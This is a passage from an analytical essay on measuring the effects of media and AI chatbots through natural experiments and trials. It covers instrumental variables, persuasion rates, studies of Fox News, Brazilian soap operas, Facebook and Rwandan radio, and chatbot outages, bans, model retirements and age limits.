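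The result also depends on how the researchers handled the data. In an earlier draft, DellaVigna and Kaplan found no effect. They counted small and large towns equally, included 546 towns with unreliable records and used four fewer states. Each of their later changes is defensible, but they made them after seeing a null result.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News on cable did have it. Random errors like these normally make an effect look smaller, so better records should have raised the estimate. Instead it fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points, which means either the errors were not random or chance had inflated the original figure.

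### From access to exposure

The 0.4-point effect is an intention-to-treat estimate because it compares towns that could get Fox News with towns that could not, whether or not anyone watched. Estimating the effect of watching takes one more step.

Suppose a cable company adds Fox News in a town of 1,000 voters. 100 already watch it by satellite, 800 will never watch it, and 100 start watching because it is now on cable. If the channel can change votes only by being watched, adding it to cable doesn't change the votes of the first 900. So if the Republicans gain five votes, all five come from the 100 new viewers, and the effect on those viewers is five percentage points.

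In general, let Z be 1 in places with access and 0 in places without it, X be exposure and Y be the outcome. If access changes the exposure of a share c of people, and exposure has an average effect of b on them, then access changes the average outcome by c × b and average exposure by c. Dividing the first by the second gives b:

b = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0])

This ratio is the effect on people whose exposure depends on access, whom economists call compliers. It doesn't cover enthusiasts who would have bought a satellite dish to watch anyway, or people who would not have watched even with access. DellaVigna and Kaplan had audience data for 568 towns. Where cable did not carry Fox News, 2.6% of residents still watched it for at least half an hour a week. Cable access added about 2.7 percentage points, so roughly half of the audience in towns with access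 lies outside the estimate. Similarly, a ratio estimate of the effect of chatbots would not cover Ruth if she would have found one to ask anyway.

Z is the instrument, and the ratio is correct only under these conditions:

- Access changes exposure. If cable access made nobody watch more, the bottom of the ratio would be zero.
- Access is unrelated to the outcomes people would have had anyway. Cable companies would violate this condition, known as independence, if they favoured towns that were already turning Republican.
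- Access affects the outcome only through exposure. Economists call this the exclusion restriction.
- Access does not reduce anyone's exposure. It would do so if some people stopped watching Fox News by satellite because it had become common.
- Access in one place does not affect outcomes in another.

Fox News may not fully satisfy the exclusion restriction. Many cable systems were full, so adding Fox News often meant dropping another channel. Martin and Yurukoglu cite a 1996 report that Fox News had replaced as many as 12 different channels across one company's systems. If a dropped channel had also influenced votes, the ratio would include the effect of losing it as well as the effect of Fox News.

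Researchers can check from their data whether access changes exposure. They can't directly test independence or the exclusion restriction because both concern potential outcomes that nobody observes, as Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs*. Researchers instead look for associations that should not exist if the instrument is valid, such as one between access to Fox News and votes cast before the channel existed. Danieli and colleagues surveyed highly cited economics papers and found that only 51% of the studies using instruments reported such a test. A study can pass and still have a flaw that the test was not designed to detect.

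### Channel numbers as an instrument

By 2008, nearly every cable subscriber could get Fox News, so few towns without it were left for comparison. Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number instead. People flicking through channels usually start among the popular ones, which have low numbers, so they are more likely to stop at Fox News if it is channel 25 than if it is channel 65. Cable systems often gave new channels the next free number, so Fox News's number depended on when the system had expanded and which other channels had joined first.

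Where Fox News had a channel number one standard deviation lower, the average household watched about 2.5 more minutes of it a week and the Republican vote share was 0.3 points higher. That is 0.3 / 2.5 = 0.12 points per weekly minute, or 7.2 points for each extra hour a week. The hourly figure is an extrapolation, because differences in channel number changed average viewing by only a few minutes. The 2.5 minutes is also an average, so a few people may have watched for hours more while everyone else watched as much as before.

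Cable companies might have given Fox News a low channel number where they expected conservative viewers. To check, Martin and Yurukoglu looked at satellite subscribers, who live in the same places and presumably have similar tastes but see a single national list of channels. Where Fox News had a low number on cable, satellite subscribers did not watch it more. Its cable number also did not predict how the county had voted in 1996. Most instrumental variables have weaker evidence behind them. However, channel numbers and votes in 2008 were related only after the researchers adjusted for local demographics, so the result depends on whether they adjusted for the right things.

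Martin and Yurukoglu also built a model of how people choose channels and how their views change as they watch. The model implies that without Fox News on cable, the Republican share would have been about 0.5 points lower in 2000 and 6.3 points lower in 2008. The 2000 figure is close to DellaVigna and Kaplan's, but the 2008 figure is much less certain because it extrapolates from the effect of a few minutes of viewing to the removal of an entire channel.

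### The persuasion rate

A shift of 0.4 points may mean that many people watched and few changed their vote, or that few watched and many of them changed it. The persuasion rate distinguishes the two. It is the share of exposed people, among those who would not otherwise have done what the message encourages, who do it because of the message. In the simplest case,

f = (y₁ − y₀) / [(e₁ − e₀) × (1 − y₀)]

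where y₁ and y₀ are the shares of people who act as the message encourages in the groups with and without access, and e₁ and e₀ are the shares exposed. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, apply this to laboratory experiments with political advertisements. Support for the party that paid for the advertisement was 53.0% among people who had not seen it and 56.8% among people who had. Everyone in one group saw it and nobody in the other did, so f = 3.8 / 47.0, or about 8%.

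Fox News needs a slightly different formula, because a party's vote share leaves out people who don't vote. When the channel wins over a Democrat, the Republicans gain a vote and the Democrats lose one, but when it wins over a non-voter, the Republicans only gain one. Let v be the Republican share of the two-party vote, t the turnout and d the share of adults who vote Democratic. If the channel is equally likely to persuade Democrats and non-voters, then

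f = (v₁ − v₀) / (e₁ − e₀) × (t₁ × t₀ / d)

Turnout was 56.0% in both groups of towns, and 30.6% of adults voted Democratic, so the last term is .560 × .560 / .306 = 1.02, which barely changes the result. For towns in the same congressional district, the vote shifted by 0.42 points and the audience grew by 12.7 points, which gives f = 1.02 × 0.42 / 12.7, or 3.4%.

| Who counts as a viewer | Compared within | Vote shift (points) | Extra viewers (points) | Persuasion rate | Rough 95% range |
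|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who recalls watching in the past week | District | 0.42 | 12.7 | 3.4% | 0.4% to 6.3% |
| Anyone who recalls watching in the past week | County | 0.69 | 8.6 | 8.3% | 2.4% to 14.1% |
| Anyone whose diary shows a full half-hour | District | 0.42 | 3.7 | 11.6% | 1.5% to 21.8% |
| Anyone whose diary shows a full half-hour | County | 0.69 | 2.5 | 28.3% | 8.3% to 48.3% |

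The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors. The highest estimate is eight times the lowest, mostly because of how DellaVigna and Kaplan counted viewers. People overstate how much news they watch, as Prior showed for Fox News, which inflates the audience and makes the persuasion rate too low. The diary measure makes the rate too high because it leaves out anyone who watched for only 20 minutes. If the channel changed that person's vote, the calculation attributes the change to the smaller group who watched for longer. If the estimated shift in votes is right, the true rate probably lies between the rates from these two measures.

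The persuasion rate is also a net figure. If Fox News wins over five viewers in 100 and drives two others to vote Democratic, the calculated gain is about three. Similarly, the average for population B did not show the 30 people whom the chatbot kept out of hospital.

### Soap operas in Brazil

When a medium spreads from place to place over many years, researchers can study outcomes that change slowly, such as how many children people have. The average number of children per woman in Brazil fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991 without any official population policy, according to Salon (2008). Over the same period, the television network Globo spread across the country with its evening soap operas, whose heroines mostly had one child or none.

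La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, compared women in areas that Globo's signal had reached with women in areas it had not yet reached. They found that access lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in any year by roughly half a percentage point, or about 5%. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in their middle and late childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later. If every woman had been exposed throughout her childbearing years, a 5% reduction would account for only about a tenth of the national decline in fertility between 1970 and 1991.

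The main objection is that Globo may have gone first to places where families were already shrinking. La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign of the reduction in births before the signal arrived, and concluded that Globo's choice of places did not explain it.

Even if Globo's arrival did reduce births, the soap operas may not have been responsible, because any television changes how couples spend their evenings. La Ferrara and colleagues found that parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name their babies after characters in that year's soap operas. This shows that parents copied something from the programmes, which makes it more plausible that they also imitated the small families in them, although copying a name is much easier than deciding not to have a third child.

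### Facebook in American colleges

Social media is harder to study this way. Sabatini (2023) points out in *The Behavioral, Economic, and Political Impact of the Internet and Social Media* that most platforms spread after fast internet access was already common, so anyone anywhere could join. Facebook's first two years were an exception. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, then admitted other colleges in stages, and students needed a college email address to join.

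In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the dates on which Facebook reached each college with a national survey of students' health. They compared changes at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a small average effect. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had harmed their academic work.

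Facebook reached the more selective colleges first, and their students' mental health might have been worsening anyway. But Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that, before Facebook arrived, mental health trends at these colleges were no different from those at colleges that got it later. It is harder to know how far their result applies today, because the exposure they studied no longer exists. In 2004 Facebook was mostly profile pages, with no news feed or smartphone app. Estimates for chatbots will also become outdated, probably faster.

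Dividing the 0.085 by the share of students who joined would not give the effect of using Facebook, because Facebook's arrival can also affect students who never use it, which violates the exclusion restriction. For example, a student without an account may feel left out when everyone else is making plans there. The 0.085 still measures the effect on a whole college, users and non-users together. An experiment that takes Facebook away from a few individuals would miss the effect of other students' use, because their friends would keep using it.

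### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Effects on people without radio reception were central to *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott's study of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Hutu militias, soldiers and civilians killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, and the radio station RTLM encouraged the killing. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated from the terrain which villages could receive RTLM's signal. Rwanda is so hilly that one village may have had good reception while its neighbour had none. He then compared villages by how many people local courts later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide.

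Participation was higher in villages with better reception. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the total, to the station. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with good reception, and these spillovers accounted for more of it than the direct effects did. A simple comparison of neighbouring villages would have understated the station's influence because violence spread into the villages without reception.

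Hills can also affect violence directly by making a village harder for militias to reach. Yanagizawa-Drott adjusted for terrain and for distance from roads and towns, but these adjustments may not have been sufficient.

Other critics doubt that the radio had this much influence. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, and most described pressure from neighbours, officials and armed groups rather than anything they had heard on the radio. He concluded in 2007 that broadcasts had only a marginal effect. Gordon Danning objected in 2018 that Yanagizawa-Drott had measured where people could receive the station, not whether they listened.

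The 10% is an estimate of the effect of reception, not of listening, so Danning's objection is not decisive. It still matters, because if few people listened, the estimated effect per listener is implausibly large unless those listeners influenced many others. Straus's interviews conflict with the 10% less than they seem to. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right, 90% of perpetrators would have taken part without the station, and some of the rest may have joined because of a neighbour who had heard it. Both groups might truthfully report that the radio had not influenced them.

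### *16 and Pregnant*

In June 2009 the American channel MTV began broadcasting *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about the difficult lives of pregnant teenagers. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine estimated in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (2015) that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3% over the following 18 months, about a quarter of the decline in that period.

The series reached the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group without access. Kearney and Levine instead compared areas where many young people watched it with areas where few did. Because interest in the series might be related to teenage pregnancy, their instrument was MTV's local ratings from before the series began. Their estimate assumes that, without the series, births would have followed parallel trends in areas with many MTV viewers and in those with few. If births had already been falling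 faster where MTV was popular, they would have attributed to the series a decline that began before it.

David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner tested this assumption in a reanalysis that they released in 2016 and published in 2020 as *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*. When they allowed trends in births to vary with an area's ethnic composition or unemployment rate, the effect disappeared. When they extended the data back, they found an apparent effect years before the series existed. Another problem was that the series began during a deep recession that affected some areas and groups much more than others.

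Kearney and Levine replied in 2016 that the critics had reproduced all of their results and that trends had been parallel from 2005, when their own data began. They argued that a false effect in one earlier period did not rule out a real break in 2009, and that their estimate held up in most of the alternative analyses.

Kearney and Levine are right that a failed placebo test does not prove the series had no effect. But the test shows that their method can find an effect of this kind when there is none, and the estimate's sensitivity to ethnic composition and unemployment suggests a specific reason. They also reported that searches and tweets about birth control increased when episodes aired. That is good evidence that the series made viewers think about contraception, but it does not show how many births the series prevented.

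ChatGPT's launch presents the same difficulty, because it became available in most of the world on one day in November 2022. Areas where people adopted it quickly differ from other areas in education, age and occupation, which all affect trends in health and income. Outages and national bans avoid part of this problem because they cut off access in some places and not others.

### What the exposure displaces

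In *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media*, a review of this research, DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2015) conclude that the effects of access to a medium often depend as much on the activity it displaces as on its content. Their leading example is violent films, which tend to make people more aggressive in laboratory experiments. But Gordon Dahl and DellaVigna (2009) found that violent crime in American cities fell on days when a violent film drew a large audience, probably because young men who might otherwise have been out drinking were in the cinema.

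Suppose that an evening at a violent film leads to two assaults per 100,000 young men, an evening of drinking leads to five, and an evening at home leads to none. If half of the audience would otherwise have been drinking and half would have stayed at home, the alternative averages 2.5 assaults, and the film prevents 0.5. If everyone in the audience would have stayed at home, the same film causes two. DellaVigna and La Ferrara express this in a formula for what happens when an activity becomes slightly more attractive:

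change in outcome = s × (β − β̄)

Here s is the share of time people spend on the activity, β is its direct effect, and β̄ is the average direct effect of everything they do, weighted by time spent. An activity that is harmful in itself (β above zero) can still reduce harm if it displaces something worse.

Natural experiments therefore have an advantage over many of the laboratory experiments that Tappin criticises. The researcher doesn't have to choose a comparison condition, because people without access do whatever they would normally do. But the estimate holds only while what they normally do stays the same, and that changes as chatbots spread.

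A change in content has a different effect from a change in access. If a soap opera unexpectedly includes a suicide, about the same people watch it as usual, so a change in their behaviour afterwards reflects the content rather than what they gave up to watch. News coverage of a celebrity's suicide offers a similar test. The live experiment on sycophancy also changed only the content.

DellaVigna and La Ferrara note that people mostly watch television for entertainment. A woman who follows a soap opera is probably not thinking about how many children to have, so her reasons for watching are probably unrelated to how many she has. They contrast this with political and financial news, which people seek out because they care about the subject. Chatbot advice is more like financial news. Ruth asked about a cough because she had one, so researchers studying medical advice need an instrument more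 than researchers studying soap operas do.

### From populations to single messages

DellaVigna and Kaplan applied their estimate to Florida, which decided the 2000 presidential election. Fox News reached about a third of the state's population, and an effect of 0.55 points, midway between their two main estimates, would have moved 10,757 votes. George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes. Even at 0.12 points, the lowest value in their range, the channel would have moved about 2,300 votes. Florida was not among the 28 states in their data, but if its voters responded like voters elsewhere, Fox News changed who became president.

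Nobody could identify any of those voters. Most Republicans who watched Fox News would have voted for Bush anyway, and the study cannot distinguish them from the people who changed their vote. It is also impossible to say which programme persuaded anyone, because the exposure was up to four years of access to a 24-hour channel. A single evening's broadcast might have had no effect, or even the opposite effect.

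Sabatini describes a similar limit in research on the internet. These studies usually lack data on what individuals do online, or even whether they go online, so researchers have to count everyone in an area with access as exposed. Averaging over whole populations lets them detect an effect of less than half a point, but it also removes the details of each person's exposure.

Suppose a chatbot became available in Ruth's region a year before it reached the neighbouring one, for reasons unrelated to anyone's health. Researchers could compare hospital admissions for pneumonia in the two regions to estimate the effect of access, including any effect of people no longer making doctor's appointments. Ruth would be counted as one admission, but the researchers would not know that she had asked the chatbot about her cough or that it had recommended waiting a week.

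## Natural experiments with chatbots

Chatbots rarely become available in one region a year before they reach its neighbour, so most natural experiments with them involve people losing access instead of gaining it. People lose access when services break down, governments block them, or companies withdraw models or exclude some of their users.

| Event | Who goes without | For how long | What they can do instead | Outcomes that could respond |
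|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Everyone using one company's service | Minutes to a day | Wait, search the web or open another chatbot | Decisions made within hours, such as a share trade or a call to a doctor |
| National ban | People in one country who don't find a way round it | Weeks | Hide their location or open another chatbot | Work output, doctor's appointments |
| Staggered release | People in places that get the product later | Weeks or months | Carry on as before or use a rival product | Work output, slower changes in health or mood |
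| Change or retirement of a model | Everyone who used the old model | Usually permanently | Use its replacement | Mood, quality of decisions |
| Age limit | Users below the limit | Until they are old enough | Lie about their age, use another chatbot or talk to friends | Mood, sleep, self-harm |

### Outages

Outages are frequent enough to study. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and internet companies between January 2025 and October 2026. In 709 of them, a language model or a tool that software developers use with it had problems for one to 24 hours, 3.6 hours on average.

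An outage is a good instrument only if its timing is unrelated to what users are going through. Among the 709 disruptions, 19% of those with a stated cause came from too many people using the service at once. If an epidemic sends millions of people to a chatbot and overloads it, a rise in hospital admissions during the outage may reflect the epidemic. Another 27% began at a cloud computing supplier, whose failure could also take down a clinic's booking website. Researchers can't just exclude such outages, because companies leave the cause out of 95% of their reports.

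In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) used 21 complete ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study how individual investors trade American shares. If ChatGPT was down from 11:00 to 12:00, the study compared trading in each company's shares between 11:00 and 11:05 with trading in the same five minutes on the previous five trading days, and so on through the hour. This controls for lasting differences between companies and for the usual pattern of trading during the day.

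During outages, individual investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower and their number of trades 6.3% lower. The test statistics imply 95% ranges of about 1% to 10% and 1% to 11%. The ranges are wide partly because the 1.56 million observations come from only 21 outages. Overloading on busy news days is unlikely to explain the fall, because those days should bring more trading. The result also held when the study left out days with company news or major economic announcements.

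The study also found that share prices moved together less during outages, which Xiaoxue He takes as evidence that ChatGPT leads investors to similar decisions. That conclusion is harder to establish without knowing what investors asked or what answers they got. The data contain no individual accounts, so they can't show whether the people who traded less ended up richer or poorer. If some investors switched to another chatbot, the effect of having no chatbot at all would be larger than 6%.

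An outage can also postpone an action instead of preventing it. Wu studied people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the release of each program and its trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of people releasing new programs was 33% below normal, and two days later it was 34% below. Three days after the outage it was 23% above normal, though the estimate ranges from 10% below to 69% above. Over all four days the shortfall was about 15%, with a range that barely excludes zero. Programs already running kept trading as usual.

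A study of the first day alone would therefore have overstated the lasting effect. Similarly, if the chatbot had been down on Sunday evening, Ruth might have asked it the same question on Monday morning.

Studies of outages can also miss effects that have become habits. Wu cites research on customer support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept working faster even when it went down. Comparing their speed just before and during an outage would wrongly suggest that the assistant had never helped them.

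### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned about four weeks later. Two groups of researchers studied the ban's effect on programmers using GitHub, a code-sharing website that records the date of every change. Both groups used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in other countries from the change in Italy, but they reached opposite conclusions.

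Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. In the two working days after Italy's ban on ChatGPT, less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to produce any output on a given day. Experienced users' overall output barely changed, although they resolved fewer reported problems over a slightly longer period. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with faulty code. In the first version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they instead reported a sizeable but brief fall in output, which they attributed to people spending time getting around the ban.

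Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before the ban began to four weeks after it ended. They estimated that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and that beginners had gained the most from having it. They attribute the disagreement to the length of the study, since writing software takes weeks of design, testing and correction that a few days of data cannot capture.

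That may be part of the answer, but the two groups also chose different comparison countries and measured output differently. Both studies depend on a single ban, and studying 88,022 programmers does not rule out the effect of something else that happened in Italy that month. The first two working days of the ban were the Monday and Tuesday before Easter, when many students in Spain and Austria were already on holiday. That could make Italian beginners look more productive by comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked for seasonal effects using actions on GitHub that people don't need ChatGPT for, such as making a project public, and concluded that these effects were unlikely to explain their result.

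Workarounds are another difficulty. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians used software that hides their location, while Bonabi and colleagues concluded that such software and switching to other models had little influence on their results. A ban today would affect many more people, but they would also have a wider choice of other chatbots.

### Staggered release

A staggered release avoids the disruption of withdrawing a tool people already use. The petition website Change.org gave an AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it gave the tool to users in Australia. According to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), AI wrote more than half of the petitions started with access to the tool during those weeks. The style of petitions changed, but their outcomes did not improve.

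So many people used the tool that low take-up can't explain the lack of improvement. However, Australians could still ask ChatGPT to write a petition, so the study measured the effect of adding a tool to the website. That effect may be smaller than the effect of writing with AI instead of without it.

### Updates that reach everyone at once

Companies usually release a new model to all their users, along with publicity that changes how people use it. They could keep some users on the old model for comparison, but Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, writes that many are unwilling to because of the cost and the inconsistent service. Tribbia, who works at Google, proposes a method that relies on an update improving some abilities more than others.

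The method gives each user a quality score, Q, which depends on what they use the model for:

Q = w₁ × q₁ + w₂ × q₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of the person's use that goes to the first kind of task, and q₁ is the model's rated quality at that task. If a model scores 4 for medical questions and 3 for legal ones, someone who asks 80% medical and 20% legal questions has a Q of 3.8, and someone with the opposite mix has 3.2. Tribbia subtracts the average Q for that version of the model to cancel out publicity and anything else that affects all users equally. The shares come from the weeks before the update, because people may start using the model more for tasks it has improved at.

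Tribbia tested the method on simulated data for 100,000 users, in which quality had a known effect on how many days a week they used the product. The method recovered 81% to 88% of the effect, and about 102% after a correction for error in the shares. An analysis that ignored versions recovered only 63%.

A simulation can show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real users. The main assumption is that people with different mixes of tasks would otherwise have had similar outcomes, after adjusting for their subscription and earlier use. In Tribbia's figures, the simulated model's score rose from 3.50 to 4.41 for coding and from 2.79 to 3.77 for creative writing, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 0.71 to 0.64. Comparing users with high and low scores therefore largely means comparing coders with writers. For medical advice, it would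 mean comparing people who often ask about symptoms with people who seldom do, and the first group is probably sicker.

App reviews seem to offer a simpler way to compare versions. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, collected 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI and matched each to the app version available when the user posted it. They flagged versions whose average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars out of five. The average change between versions was also about 0.3 stars, so a flagged update wasn't necessarily unusual. Common complaints included content filters, login failures, advertisements and duller conversation, and some reviewers wrote about addiction or mental health.

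Ratings measure satisfaction, which can rise or fall along with harm. Users may rate an app lower after it adds a filter that protects teenagers, or higher after its chatbot becomes more flattering. Reviews are also voluntary, and a user in hospital probably won't write one. Munira and Manikonda did not follow the same people from one version to the next, so a rating can fall because different people are posting. A company can also change the model on its own servers without releasing a new version of the app.

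### Lost companions and age limits

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after paying users complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the retirement (OpenAI, 2026). Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o on a given day, but that could be hundreds of thousands of people, according to The Decoder. These users could still use newer models, so the retirement allows a comparison between models, as the sycophancy experiment did.

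Researchers have studied such losses mainly through online posts. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the daily mood and topics of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners before and after the August change. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) listed 30 occasions on which a company altered or shut down an AI companion. It analysed 19 of them, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it, and used three forums on other subjects to check for general trends.

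After an average change, the odds that software would classify a post as suicidal rose by 11.5%, with a 95% range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The odds for anxiety rose by 10.1%. The increase in suicidal posts was larger when the change took away something central to the relationship.

These figures may overstate the rise in distress. Apart from complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included most changes only if users had reacted badly, so their list favours changes that upset people. Upset users may also post more while everyone else posts as usual. The software relies on word patterns, so it might classify a post mourning a chatbot that has "died" as suicidal. Do and colleagues present the results as changes in what communities write, not as effects on individuals' health.

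Even a real rise in distress after losing a chatbot would not show that people had been better off with it than if they had never used it. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, written by clinicians, argues that losing something can itself hurt. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that when Replika's company temporarily removed erotic role-play from the app in 2023, negative posts remained more common for almost a month. By contrast, participants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* became less lonely, but they had agreed to stop using AI for two weeks in return for $40 a week.

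An age limit provides a natural comparison group. In late 2025 Character.AI restricted users under 18 to two hours of chat a day and then ended their open-ended chats by 25 November, as Fortune (2025) reported. Researchers could compare the change in 17-year-olds' mental health with the change among 18-year-olds, who kept their access. Because the limit took effect gradually, researchers can't look for a sudden change on a single day. Some 17-year-olds may also have passed as adults or moved to another chatbot.

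The limit also came with other help, which violates the exclusion restriction. Character.AI gave teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. A notice from the California Department of Public Health directed families to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. If more teenagers then contacted 988, they might have been more distressed or might just have heard about the line.

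No published study appears to have examined medical records, emergency visits or crisis-line contacts around the withdrawal of GPT-4o or the limits on under-18s. National crisis-line totals would probably be too crude to detect an effect. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* reports more than 600,000 contacts a month and a steady rise, which may have slowed after 988 lost a specialised service for LGBTQ+ young people in 2025. That service had handled a tenth of all contacts. If 200,000 American teenagers lost their chatbot and 1% of them contacted 988 as a result, the extra 2,000 contacts would be about 0.3% of a month's total.

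### How dilution hides an effect

Suppose a chatbot fails for a day in one region but not in the next. In the affected region, 2% of people would have asked it for health advice that day. Half of them switch to another chatbot and get equally good advice. For the other half, losing the conversation raises the chance of seeing a doctor that week by 5 percentage points. The change in the region as a whole is

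0.02 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.05 percentage points

If 10% of people normally see a doctor in a given week, the figure rises to 10.05%. The number of people needed in each region to detect a difference d is roughly

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the normal rate. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With p = 0.10 and d = 0.0005, n is about 5.6 million.

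Individual usage records reduce this number by letting researchers leave out people whom the outage could not have affected. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's regular users would have asked for health advice that day, and that half of them again switch:

| People compared | Share who would have asked | Effect on the group (points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the region | 2% | 0.05 | 5.6 million |
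| Regular users | 10% | 0.25 | 226,000 |
| People who tried to ask | 100% | 2.5 | 2,300 |

The required sample size falls with the square of the effect, so an effect 50 times as large needs a sample 1/2,500 the size. The ratio estimate lacks this advantage because dividing 0.05 points by the 1% of people who went without advice gives the original 5 points but also multiplies the error by 100.

Even 5.6 million people may be too few, because the formula treats each person's visit to the doctor as independent of everyone else's, but a flu outbreak or a public holiday changes the rate across a whole region. If such events typically make the difference between the two regions vary by 0.5 points from week to week, researchers would need about (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 784 similar outages, however many people lived in the regions.

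To identify people who tried to ask a chatbot for health advice during an outage, a company would need a system that saved their questions before it failed. Failed logins wouldn't be enough, because they don't record what people wanted to ask. Researchers could then compare these people with others who asked for health advice at the same time on a normal day, if they could link both groups to medical records.

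Without the company's records, researchers depend on panels of people who agree to have their browsing monitored. Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht studied the desktop browsing of more than 1 million Americans in 2022 and 2023 and found 2,041 who had started using a chatbot, according to UCLA Anderson Review. A panel of that size would include many more users today, but in the example above it would need 226,000 regular users affected by the outage and another 226,000 for comparison.

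## Randomised trials of chatbot advice

Researchers who can randomly assign access to a chatbot don't have to wait for an outage or a ban. Random assignment removes prior differences between users and non-users, but people in a trial may behave differently than they would at home. They may read advice they would normally ignore, and they may answer questions about it five minutes later.

### Why experiments and surveys disagreed

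By the 1950s, a single message from psychologists could often change the opinions of a third to a half of the participants in an experiment. But surveys of election campaigns, such as the one in Erie County, found that few voters changed sides. The psychologist Carl Hovland (1959) argued in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* that both findings could be right because the two methods study different situations.

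Everyone in an experiment receives the message, while people at home choose what to read and hear, and mostly choose what they already agree with. Experimenters usually ask for opinions straight after the message, whereas survey interviewers may ask weeks later, when friends and family have had time to argue against it. Experimenters also tend to pick subjects on which people have no firm views, while election surveys ask about long-standing loyalties.

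Hovland also thought that surveys measured exposure badly. In *Experimental Designs for Political Communication Research* (2008), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar describes experiments he ran with Stephen Ansolabehere in which more than half of the participants could not recall a political advertisement half an hour after seeing it. Such errors can reverse a result. People who saw negative advertisements in the experiments became less likely to say they would vote, but survey researchers who relied on people's memories concluded that negative advertising encouraged voting. Interest in politics probably explains the discrepancy, because interested people are more likely both to remember advertisements and to vote.

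Some chatbot trials have participants talk to a chatbot, which measures the effect a conversation can have. Others only offer participants a chatbot and let them decide whether to use it. These trials measure the effect of making the chatbot available, and the people who never open it lower the average.

### Paying people to give up a medium

Researchers can also study the effects of something people already use by having some of them stop using it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow asked American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They randomly chose some of the 1,661 who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate just before the 2018 midterm elections.

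People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, which they spent partly watching television alone and partly with family and friends. They became less informed about the news and less polarised in their political views, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. In a larger experiment before the 2020 election, Allcott, Gentzkow and others found that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. The control groups also left, but for one week instead of six.

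Participants in this design already use the medium and can fill the time however they like, so the comparison condition is realistic. The design leaves out the people who value the medium most, because they would refuse the money. Like the studies of lost AI companions, it measures the effect of stopping, not of never having started.

Researchers have since paid people to give up AI for two weeks, but this is harder to enforce than a break from Facebook. Facebook users have one account that researchers can check, whereas someone who gives up ChatGPT can open a rival chatbot in seconds. The design also works better for studying daily habits than occasional advice. For example, two weeks without a chatbot would have affected Ruth only if they had included the Sunday when she had a fever.

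### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

The largest trial of chatbot advice with recorded medical outcomes took place at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, first randomly assigned 117 doctors to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group. Then, whenever a patient booked online with an exposed doctor, there was a 50% chance that a computer would send the patient a link to a medical chatbot and a message encouraging its use. Patients of unexposed doctors never got the link.

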